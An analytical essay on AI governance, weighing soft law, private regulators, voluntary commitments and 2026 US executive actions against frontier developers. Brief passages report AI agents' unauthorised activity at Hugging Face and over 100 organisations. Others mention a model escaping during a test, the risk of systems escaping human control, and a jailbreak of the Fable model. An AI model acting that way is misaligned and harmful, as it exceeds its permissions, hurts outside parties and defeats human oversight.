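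On 1 December the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set level. For the first level, the main criterion would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

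Altman and Brockman argued that even a system that behaves as intended could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If they are right, the learning that iterative deployment depends on stops working at some point, because people can't correct errors they can't recognise.

### Consent

People outside OpenAI suffer much of the harm from its errors, and most of them never agreed to take part in the trials. A hospital that tests a drug has to tell its patients and let them refuse. In April 2025, OpenAI did not announce the new version of ChatGPT to users because it expected them to find the change subtle. Those users had at least chosen to use ChatGPT, whereas Hugging Face became a target without agreeing to take part. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents.

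OpenAI's closest reply is in an earlier statement of its approach to safety, where it says that everyone affected by AI should have "a significant say" in how it develops further, and that firsthand experience has brought people into the discussion more effectively than anything they could have learned without it. The reply has some merit, because hardly anyone in 2021 could have given a useful opinion about chatbots, and a company that worked in secret until it had something overwhelming would leave the public with even less choice. But having a say in future development doesn't mean that people consented to what has already happened, and OpenAI decides how much weight their views get.

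Nobody could get consent from every person a new technology might harm. Pedestrians never agreed to share the streets with learner drivers, and Thierer's doctrine doesn't require their agreement. Societies usually make up for this lack of consent with general rules and compensation for the injured. A company can do a little by itself. After the sycophancy episode, for example, OpenAI promised to announce updates and try them on volunteers first, which helps its users but not bystanders.

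OpenAI does say that the public should decide beforehand about one kind of experiment, fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. In September 2026 it wrote that nobody should pursue this until it can be done safely. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company saying that the decision must depend on "informed democratic choices". The December proposal also leaves society to decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. It doesn't specify how anyone would enforce that decision or what part governments would play.

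## Soft law and industry self-governance

Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI developers but left open how anyone would enforce them. Advocates of permissionless innovation answer such questions by recommending soft law, such as codes, standards and pledges, and they want existing statutes and courts to deal with whatever soft law fails to prevent. A safety framework looks very much like soft law. If it is, people who recommend soft law as the alternative to regulation may have trouble objecting to frameworks at all.

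### The pacing problem

The case for soft law rests on the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than the law can. Jennifer Huddleston, a technology policy analyst, gives an example in The Hill's *Is ‘soft law’ the solution for tech policy problems?* It took almost 50 years for half of American households to get a telephone, but only five for half to get a mobile phone, which left far less time to write rules for mobile phones.

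Rules take time because an American agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer them and defend the result in court. Congress can take even longer. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill on driverless cars, but the Senate never voted on its own version. Meanwhile, the Department of Transportation issued voluntary guidance that invited manufacturers to publish their own safety assessments.

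Huddleston had already helped turn cases like this into a general account in *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), which she wrote, under the name Skees, with Ryan Hagemann and Thierer. The paper described "the twilight of the traditional regulatory system" and its gradual replacement by informal arrangements. Hagemann's American Action Forum summary, *What Policymakers Need to Know About Soft Law*, lists driverless cars, commercial drones, internet-connected devices and advanced medical technologies among the fields where this had already happened. Hagemann and his colleagues predicted that soft law would become normal in a great many industries "for better or worse", which could happen even if it worked badly, and they suggested ways to restrain its risks.

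Thierer (2023), in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and recommends soft law for AI. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI changes faster than legislatures and agencies can write rules for it.
2. So a detailed rule will often be out of date by the time it takes effect.
3. Companies, professional bodies and agencies can write and revise informal norms much faster.
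4. Existing law can deal with serious harms that these norms don't prevent.
5. So soft law, with existing law behind it, should govern AI.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) provides good evidence that rules tied to particular techniques can become outdated. Lawmakers had tried to identify the most powerful models by technical characteristics, such as the computing power used to train them. Developers then found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning could make a model much stronger, and many of the thresholds would have missed the resulting models. A rule against giving novices instructions for a nerve agent would have held up better, because it doesn't mention any particular technique.

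Developers have a pacing problem too. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that models' abilities are advancing faster than the tests companies rely on to keep them within bounds. A company that knows what to test for can at least rewrite a test in weeks. Thierer also blames partisanship and dysfunction in Congress for the shortage of new laws, but that part of the shortage has little to do with AI, and a different Congress could end it.

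Line 4 fails for the largest harms, because no court can undo them and no company could pay for them. The argument also depends on the unstated premise that companies will follow norms that nobody can enforce.

### Thierer's instruments

Thierer agrees with advocates of precaution that developers should build good practices into a system from the start and that people should stay involved at critical stages so they can correct it. He calls both ideas wise, and objects only to the assumption that regulators must always impose them from above. He would rather rely on the following instruments.

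| Instrument | How it works | Why a company might go along |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish methods for finding and managing risks. | Its customers may ask for them. |
| Professional codes | Associations of engineers and computer scientists set out how their members should behave. | Its staff care about their standing. |
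| Multistakeholder processes | An agency brings companies, academics and campaigners together to agree on good practice. | It helped write the result. |
| Voluntary audits | Internal or outside reviewers check a system for faults. | It would rather find the faults before its customers do. |
| Insurance | An insurer sets conditions and charges more for risky practices. | It pays a lower premium. |

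Thierer cites the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects, as a reason to keep audits voluntary. Early studies sometimes ran to fewer than 10 pages, but the average is now over 600 pages and takes four and a half years. A developer may update an AI system every week, so an official audit that took this long would be obsolete before it was finished. This is a serious objection to a badly designed mandate, but a company that audits its own model can avoid this delay by stopping when it has learned enough.

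Thierer counts on existing law to back up these instruments. Consumer protection agencies can punish a company for deceptive promises, and regulators can recall dangerous products. In February 2023 Tesla had to correct the self-driving software in more than 300,000 cars, which it could do by sending them an update. A developer can't correct every copy of a model this way once it has published the weights.

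A safety framework combines several soft-law instruments. It is a company's own code, it follows a pattern that METR helped to standardise, and some developers now let outside assessors check their work. The legal scholar Marchant, in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also lists oversight systems within a corporate board as a kind of soft law. By that standard, the Anthropic board's power to review a Risk Report is soft law too.

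### Ball's private regulators

Ball's 2025 proposal tries to give companies a stronger reason to comply. It would work like this:

1. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private regulators that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
2. Each private regulator publishes its own standards for safety and security.
3. A developer decides whether to join and which regulator to choose. The regulator audits it once a year and certifies it if it meets the standards.
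4. Nobody can then sue the developer in tort (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence) for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The regulator can also withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards.
6. The commission audits the regulators periodically and can revoke the licence of one that behaves negligently, for example by ignoring violations.

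Ball proposes immunity for developers because he thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern misuse. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, and people will use AI for at least as many purposes as they use telephones. If courts took the lead, judges and juries without expertise would write the first safety standards, based on whichever cases happened to reach them. The immunity would resemble Section 230's, except that developers would have to earn it.

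The protection would cover only misuse by others. A developer would still be liable if its own model escaped during a test and harmed strangers, so certification would not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach. Ball would also accept a limit on the immunity, making it complete only below, say, $500 million of property damage. Above that, a court might presume the developer had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise, or there might be no protection.

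Developers might all choose the most lenient regulator. Ball's answer is that when the commission revokes a regulator's licence, every developer under it loses its immunity, including those that did nothing wrong. Careful companies would therefore avoid a lax regulator. Ball would create by law the kind of mutual dependence that American nuclear operators faced after Three Mile Island, when another accident at any plant could have closed them all. The operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied it, called them "hostages of each other".

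The threat of losing immunity might not be enough to keep a developer from choosing the laxest regulator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this regulator saves the developer $50 million a year, that immunity is worth $1 billion to it, and that choosing this regulator adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of losing immunity. The expected loss is 0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million, which is less than the saving, so the developer chooses the lax regulator. It would choose a stricter one only if the added chance were above 5 points. The commission might also hesitate to revoke the immunity of several leading developers at once, and the developers would know that.

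The other worry is capture, since much of the expertise a private regulator needs is inside the companies it would oversee. Ball suggests requiring the regulator's staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off its board, and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. These rules address individuals' conflicts of interest, but the regulator itself would still need developers to choose it. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, since the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. According to the official inquiry into the crisis, Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

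In its review of a frontier developer's separate proposal to policymakers, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, a government-run system might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It also argued that liability for severe harms, without blanket immunity, would give a developer's other obligations consequences. Ball gives up part of that liability to persuade developers to join, which is worthwhile only if certification prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have.

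Google has since made a similar proposal. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, suggests that an industry-backed body under federal oversight could set standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits. With a single body, developers couldn't choose a more lenient regulator, but there would also be no competing approaches to learn from, and Ball considers that learning essential.

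### Do companies keep to soft law?

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant conducted what was then the largest survey of soft law for AI. They collected 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019, including principles, standards and codes, and classified them using up to 107 variables and themes. Public bodies had created 36 per cent of the programmes, and about 90 per cent dated from 2017 to 2019. *How soft law is used in AI governance*, published by Brookings, reports that only about 30 per cent publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation, such as a committee or a set of indicators. The survey covered what the documents contained rather than their effects, and a code without an enforcement mechanism may still influence people.

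*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) provides better evidence about conduct. Wang, Huang and colleagues studied 16 companies that had signed eight commitments the White House secured from 2023 onwards. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and searched what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024 for evidence of each. Two researchers separately scored all 480 items, agreed on 76 per cent, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

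The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13, though it had signed only in July 2024. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower one.)

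A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and companies have good reason to keep their security measures private. They have less reason to hide rewards for people who report flaws, since those work only if people know about them, yet the average score for that commitment was 34 per cent. Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, and such reports also help advertise the models.

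The scores don't measure how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to what the White House asked for. If so, the companies would have met some of the commitments without signing them.

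After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical manufacturers adopted a code called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members had not improved their environmental performance faster than other firms, and had probably improved more slowly. At the time, the industry association had no real penalties for members that ignored the code. The nuclear operators' institute has a much better reputation, but it also had the backing of a federal regulator and insurers who cared about its findings. Companies seem to follow soft law when compliance is in their interest or when someone can penalize them for failing to comply.

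### When companies rewrite their own rules

Thierer sees revision as one of soft law's main advantages. He borrows Charles Lindblom's 1959 argument that good policy comes from "muddling through", with small steps and repeated corrections.

In February 2026 Anthropic used its freedom to revise its commitments and dropped its earlier pledge to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. OpenAI already had a clause allowing it to adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, the company says, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

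There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's clause. If a rival already sells an equally dangerous model without safeguards, an attacker whom OpenAI turns away can go to the rival, so OpenAI's strictness prevents less harm than before. But suppose four careful companies with similar clauses each use ten safeguards, and a fifth company releases a model with two. Each of the four could drop to three and still be stricter than the fifth. Each might also conclude, correctly, that its own change added little to the total risk, because attackers could already use the fifth company's model. If all four made this change, their safeguards would fall nearly to the level of the least careful company's.

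Critics had warned of something like this. Lawfare describes a race to the bottom in which individual labs keep sacrificing a little safety until they can coordinate. The LessWrong essay likewise attributes the weakening of developers' commitments to a coordination problem rather than a lack of goodwill. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* concludes that developers who might benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write the rules that bind them.

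A revision can be a correction or a retreat, depending on the reason for it. Anthropic's longer testing interval is the kind of correction Thierer has in mind, because the company had learned something about testing. It gave up the pause pledge for a different reason, arguing that careless rivals would set the pace if it stopped alone. That may well be right, but Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, and it isn't evidence that the danger was smaller than the company had thought.

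Dropping the pledge was still more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it later. Anthropic still showed restraint afterward, as the delay that November showed, but it chose that delay when it judged the cost acceptable. People wanted the old pledge for times when stopping would be very expensive, and a promise that a company can withdraw at such times gives them little protection.

Being easy to revise is therefore useful in the parts of a framework that concern methods, such as how often to test or which classifiers to use, because companies are still learning about these, but it weakens a promise to stop. A company could reduce this conflict without any new law by making its rules easy to tighten and slow to loosen. For example, it might publish any weaker threshold 90 days before using it and require approval from people who don't share in its profits. The company could revise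 that rule too, but outsiders would notice.

### What a defender of soft law can object to

Someone who recommends soft law can't consistently object to a safety framework merely because it restrains developers or applies before any harm has occurred. Every code of conduct restrains developers, and Thierer recommends voluntary audits and wants developers to think about safety while they are designing a system. According to the Mercatus Center's *Soft Law*, he presents such informal governance as a way to balance permissionless innovation with "responsible innovation", whose supporters want people other than a technology's customers to have a say in it.

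Someone might accept soft law only as the lesser evil, preferring a code to a statute but no restraint to either. They could then oppose safety frameworks whenever no statute was likely. This position is consistent, but it doesn't match what Thierer says. He calls the aims of precaution wise and praises audits for making products better. Holding it would also mean giving up the claim that soft law can manage the risks of AI, which is meant to reassure people who would otherwise want regulation.

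Another objection is that voluntary practices later become law. The Federation of American Scientists recommends this path, with flexible soft law as a trial before legislators make anything permanent. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding AI bills in US states have failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. Opponents of mandates therefore have some reason to worry when a company publishes a new precaution. But any standard or code that Thierer recommends could also become law, and the objection is really to the legislators who copy voluntary practices.

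The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Limits of 'Soft Law' Approach to Tech Regulation* questions whether regulation can ever be voluntary and non-coercive. This is a reasonable objection to guidance from an agency with power over a company's other business, but a much weaker one to a rule that a company wrote because its own staff were worried.

Anyone can still object to a framework's content. Thierer could argue that Anthropic should not treat its expectations as proof that AI research has accelerated, or that OpenAI's filters block too many legitimate security researchers. He could also argue that a particular safeguard's burdens outweigh its benefits. Standards committees and professional associations routinely have such arguments, and a developer that loses one can change its framework without a legislature's approval.

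## Voluntary commitments made under government pressure

Thierer recommends industry codes as an alternative to regulation, but an industry may adopt a code because officials have pressured it to. Jawboning is informal government pressure on private parties to do what officials have not ordered, or could not order, by law. President Kennedy used it in April 1962, when U.S. Steel raised its price by $6 a ton and no statute allowed him to stop the increase. He denounced the company at a press conference, the Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry, and the Pentagon moved orders to steelmakers that had kept their prices down. U.S. Steel withdrew the increase within three days.

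### Jawboning, persuasion, bargaining and law

Suppose an official wants an AI developer to postpone a release by a month. He can persuade the company by showing it evidence of a flaw in its safeguards, or bargain by offering the help of government hackers if it waits. If a statute gives him the power, he can order the delay, and the company can usually challenge the order in court. He can also jawbone, or pressure the company informally, by mentioning that its bid for an unrelated contract is still undecided.

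Bargaining and jawboning are easy to confuse because both attach a consequence to the company's answer. An official has made a threat if refusing leaves the company worse off than if he had never called; otherwise, he has made an offer. An agency that buys only tested models has set a condition on its own purchases, but one that cancels an existing contract for office software because the seller won't delay a new model has threatened the seller. The distinction is hard to draw when the government controls so much of a company's business that nobody can say what would have happened without the call.

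### What the courts have decided

In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from unsuitable books. It could not prosecute anyone, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions to the attorney general. A police officer would then visit to ask what they had done. The main distributor of Bantam paperbacks in the state stopped selling the listed titles, and the publishers sued. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court ruled for them, because people don't lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution from public officers. The Court also objected that the commission gave no hearing and that no court supervised it.

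*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) sets the current test for when government pressure violates the First Amendment. Maria Vullo regulated insurance companies in New York. According to the National Rifle Association, she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its legal violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials violate the First Amendment if their conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Relevant evidence includes the official's words and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. An appeals court nevertheless ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

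In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue and didn't decide whether officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had begun before most of the pressure, so the plaintiffs couldn't show that officials had caused their losses or would cause more.

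These rulings offer little help to anyone who objects to an AI safety commitment. They concern speech, and a developer would first have to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But people can read source code, unlike a model's weights. Officials could also say they were worried about hacking and did not want to suppress anyone's opinions.

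The other difficulty is finding a plaintiff. In both *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, the company under pressure complied and somebody else sued. For an AI model, the equivalent plaintiffs would be the customers who had to go without it. After *Murthy*, they would have to prove that the developer wouldn't have held the model back anyway, which is very hard to do if the developer has a published safety framework.

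### Tim Wu's defence of threats

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in a 2011 essay called "Agency Threats" that regulators are sometimes right to threaten. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. When an industry is changing fast, a regulator can't tell which practices will turn out to be harmful.
2. A formal rule takes years to make and is hard to undo, so an early rule may fix the wrong practice in place.
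3. If the regulator does nothing, a harmful practice may become entrenched.
4. A warning takes days, and the regulator can drop it if it proves mistaken.
5. So in such an industry, threats may work better than rules until the regulator knows more.

The first two lines are very close to Thierer's argument from the pacing problem. But Wu was thinking mainly of agencies that threatened to use powers they already had, and those powers limit what the agencies can demand. Jerry Brito, then Thierer's colleague at the Mercatus Center, replied in 2014 that a company can't easily challenge a threat in court and will usually give in, so an agency can use threats to get concessions it could never have got by making a rule.

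Four questions follow from the cases and from this exchange.

1. Did officials threaten the company, openly or by implication?
2. Was the threat credible, given their powers and what they had done before?
3. Could the company refuse without losing something it would otherwise have had?
4. Could a court or a legislature review what the officials did?

A commitment is coerced if the first two answers are yes and the third is no. The fourth answer affects how long a bad demand is likely to last.

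A threat can work even if the government is not very likely to carry it out. Suppose a delay would cost a company $200 million, while an order to take the model off the market would cost it $2 billion. The company should accept the delay if refusing would raise the chance of such an order by more than 10 percentage points.

### The July 2023 pledges

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight commitments. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), these included internal and external testing before release, protecting unreleased model weights, and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. On 12 September the White House announced that eight more companies had joined. O'Brien and Miller, reporting on the first group, pointed out that the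 commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The administration said in the same announcement that it was drafting an executive order and would seek legislation. Signing didn't exempt anyone from these measures, though the announcement could be read as a threat. Biden's order that October imposed reporting duties on developers of the largest models, whether or not they had signed. A company that refused would have lost goodwill and probably some influence over the drafting. Apple didn't sign until July 2024 and suffered no obvious penalty, though it may not have been asked sooner.

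Agreeing also required little of the companies. The pledges had no deadlines, and the researchers who later scored the companies' compliance suspected that the first signatories were already doing much of what they promised. The arrangement was public, though no court could review it. On these facts, the 2023 pledges look much more like the result of persuasion than of coercion.

### The executive order of June 2026

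On Wednesday 20 May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. About three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already on their way, the White House cancelled it. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on a worry within the industry that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing regime and give China the lead.

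Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, identifies two notable changes. The government would get a model up to 30 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. The order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the responsible agencies must consult.

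The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) tells the National Security Agency to decide, using a classified test of hacking ability, which AI systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government early access and help it choose the trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. (Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes this disclaimer as an addition made after May, but Frazier and Rozenshtein had already quoted it from the leaked draft.)

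The disclaimer covers only its own section, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government, so if officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer couldn't sue them under the order for exceeding the 30-day limit.

The full wait is also longer than the 30 days, which cover only the period before release to the trusted partners. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order sets no limit on how long only those partners may have access. The same article argues that a mandatory system would have needed a statute, and that leading companies may join a voluntary one because being a trusted partner protects their position against smaller rivals.

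On 2 June, then, there was no visible threat behind the order. The lawyers Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, advised developers that they could choose when and how to take part, but that a company which declined might face criticism if its model later did harm. Taking part wasn't free either. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball's observation that a frontier model earns its best margins in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasted four months, a 30-day wait would use up a quarter of it. (Had every developer waited equally long, rivals' models would have been late as well, and each would have lost less.)

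### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government sent Anthropic an export control directive. The company had to block access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

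Anthropic set out its objections the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had described a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) only verbally, and it amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other companies' models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that applying this standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic is not a neutral source, and the government may have known something it didn't disclose. RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) cites reports that the directive followed a warning from Amazon, and that officials feared China might gain access to Mythos.

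The directive was a mandate with the clearest legal force of these restraints, since Anthropic had no legal right to ignore it. Wilful violations of the main export control statute can bring fines of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. Review was rather weak, because the statute exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary procedure for challenging agencies in court, although constitutional claims remain possible.

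Anthropic restored public access to Fable on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* recounts that the company had by then negotiated privately with the White House and added a new safety filter, which the Commerce Department's AI laboratory tested. Anthropic agreed to the filter although the directive did not call for it. The original order concerned foreigners, but the filter applied to Americans too. Officials had used a power over exports to get a domestic product changed. *Vullo* describes a similar exchange, in which a regulator offers leniency on one matter to get what she wants on another.

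On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned to open it to everyone, but at the government's request the company first released it to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. The list was secret, and no one could apply to join it. Officials approved a broad launch on 8 July.

No evidence has come out that anyone threatened OpenAI, but officials had just shown what they could do to a competitor, so they hardly needed to make an explicit threat. OpenAI lost about 12 days of wider sales by agreeing to the request, while refusing risked an order of unknown length after customers had started to rely on the model. Mail.ru's *Politico рассказало о тоске по Байдену в техногигантах США*, a Russian summary of Politico's reporting, says AI companies were afraid even to ask the White House for clearer rules in case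 it responded with export controls. It adds that Altman told employees the company had to cooperate with the government on security even when it disagreed.

OpenAI gave a different reason for the limited launch, saying it was the fastest route to a general release while the company helped officials design a better process. Both explanations can be true. On the four questions, the implied threat was credible, refusal looked dangerous, and there was no formal decision to appeal. The GPT-5.6 delay is the clearest case of jawboning among these episodes, though the evidence is circumstantial.

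In early August the main developers met officials at the White House and settled the voluntary review process that the June order had called for. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy and that the terms stayed secret, which meant that companies not at the meeting could not find out what they were being invited to join.

### The September accord

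On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review, the accord has four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors ensure that problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties, names no supervising agency, and leaves open who qualifies as an auditor and whether the public will see the results.

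Anthropic and OpenAI already had much of this oversight, so they gave up very little by signing. This raises the same causation problem as *Murthy*, because it is hard to tell which of their precautions resulted from the accord.

What a company risked by staying away is less clear. The accord contains no threats, and Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this time, though the White House may not have invited them. But Nvidia needs the government's permission to sell advanced chips in China, and Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon. Three weeks later, Londoño (2026) wrote in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction frontier AI companies "faces few clear limits". Such power can make even a polite request threatening, but it doesn't show why these six companies signed.

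### Who objects, and to what

Several free-market organisations warned of risks in the June order before any harm had occurred. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout praised the rejection of licensing but warned that a review based on classified tests could "grow teeth later". He said a future administration might use it to influence models' outputs, or only the richest companies might get through it quickly. He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device to which the government would have held a spare key, and the export controls on encryption from the same period. In CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews worried that cooperation on security would become an unofficial system of governance that favoured selected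 firms.

By the end of June, these warnings seemed to have been right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto involuntary licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew, not even the administration.

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a July article for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) concluded that informal review might be worse than an "FDA for AI". He dislikes the FDA model, which he expects to bring political favouritism and capture by industry. But an agency created by Congress would have to decide on technical grounds linked to specific risks, publish its reasons and let companies appeal. A developer under informal review gets none of these protections and can still lose its product.

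The argument is persuasive about procedure, but a formal agency could easily do more damage overall. OpenAI waited 12 days, while the drug lag lasted years even though the FDA had to give reasons and drug companies could appeal. Londoño's comparison works best for a company the administration dislikes, since it benefits most from rules officials can't bend.

The Cato Institute was warmer about the September accord. Its commentary welcomed a scheme that lets companies choose auditors who need no government licence and that could reveal faults before anyone gets hurt. But it kept its July complaint about informal government power. The accord spells out what companies must do but not what the government may do to them, so a company could pass every audit and still receive an export order.

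Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, describes much the same problem from the left. Conner imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while leaving out its Democratic counterpart, though he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He would give the state more power than the free-market critics would, with Congress letting the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Londoño also asks Congress for a statute, but one limited to significant risks, and Anthropic said in its June statement that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. All three want officials to have to act through law, though they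 differ on how much to regulate AI.

Others complain that voluntary measures are too weak. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a voluntary review can't reach a developer that is reckless, answers to a foreign adversary or simply changes its mind. The National Law Review notes that the accord has no legal consequences for noncompliance and lets companies hire their own assessors.

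### Coerced and toothless at once

These complaints can both be right, because a government can pressure a company into making a pledge that carries no penalty for breaking it. A schoolboy who has to sign an apology or miss the football match is under real pressure to sign, even if nobody will check afterwards whether he is sorry.

| Case | Pressure to agree | Stated penalty for not complying afterwards |
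|---|---|---|
| July 2023 pledges | Weak | None |
| Review under the June 2026 order | Weak until 12 June, then strong | None |
| Fable 5 directive | Legal compulsion | Fines or prison |
| GPT-5.6 delay | Probably strong | None |
| September 2026 accord | Uncertain | None |

The last column covers only stated penalties. A company that breaks the accord faces none, apart from whatever the Federal Trade Commission may do about broken promises, but the administration can still use its export powers or withhold contracts and goodwill. It can ignore a friendly company's failure to hire an auditor and punish an unfriendly one for something much less serious. If enforcement is that selective, the pledge does little for safety but gives officials a lot of leverage over companies.

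Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes an example of such leverage. Anthropic could in theory have ignored a White House request, because the government had no specific authority to block a model, but doing so would have worsened an already poor relationship. A company can't appeal against a bad relationship or be sure that following the rules will repair it.

### Why this is the doctrine's hardest case

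Followers of Thierer oppose licensing laws because they believe nobody should need an official's permission to innovate. They support most codes that companies write for themselves. A pledge made at the government's request is harder for them to judge because it is soft law, which they prefer, but it may also amount to a requirement that companies get permission.

Soft law is quick because it avoids formal procedure, but this also means that people outside the negotiations have no chance to object and courts may have no final decision to review. Hagemann, Huddleston and Thierer recognised that soft law needs restraints, but there is a tension between relying on it for speed and asking for procedures that would slow it down.

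There is a deeper problem with the incentives:

1. A company will follow a voluntary standard if it serves the company's interests, or if someone can make it pay for refusing.
2. Some precautions protect strangers and don't serve the company's interests.
3. So for those precautions, a voluntary standard needs someone who can make the company pay.
4. If officials do this informally, they are jawboning.
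5. So soft law for those precautions is either ineffective or coercive, unless somebody other than the government supplies the pressure.

The first line is a little too cynical, because some executives and employees do care about strangers. The second line doesn't cover everything in a safety framework, since the theft of a model's weights hurts the company as well as outsiders. The exception in the last line is the best reply a defender of soft law has. Insurers, large customers and a company's own staff can all penalize the company without any threat from the state. But they did not negotiate the August review framework or sign the September accord.

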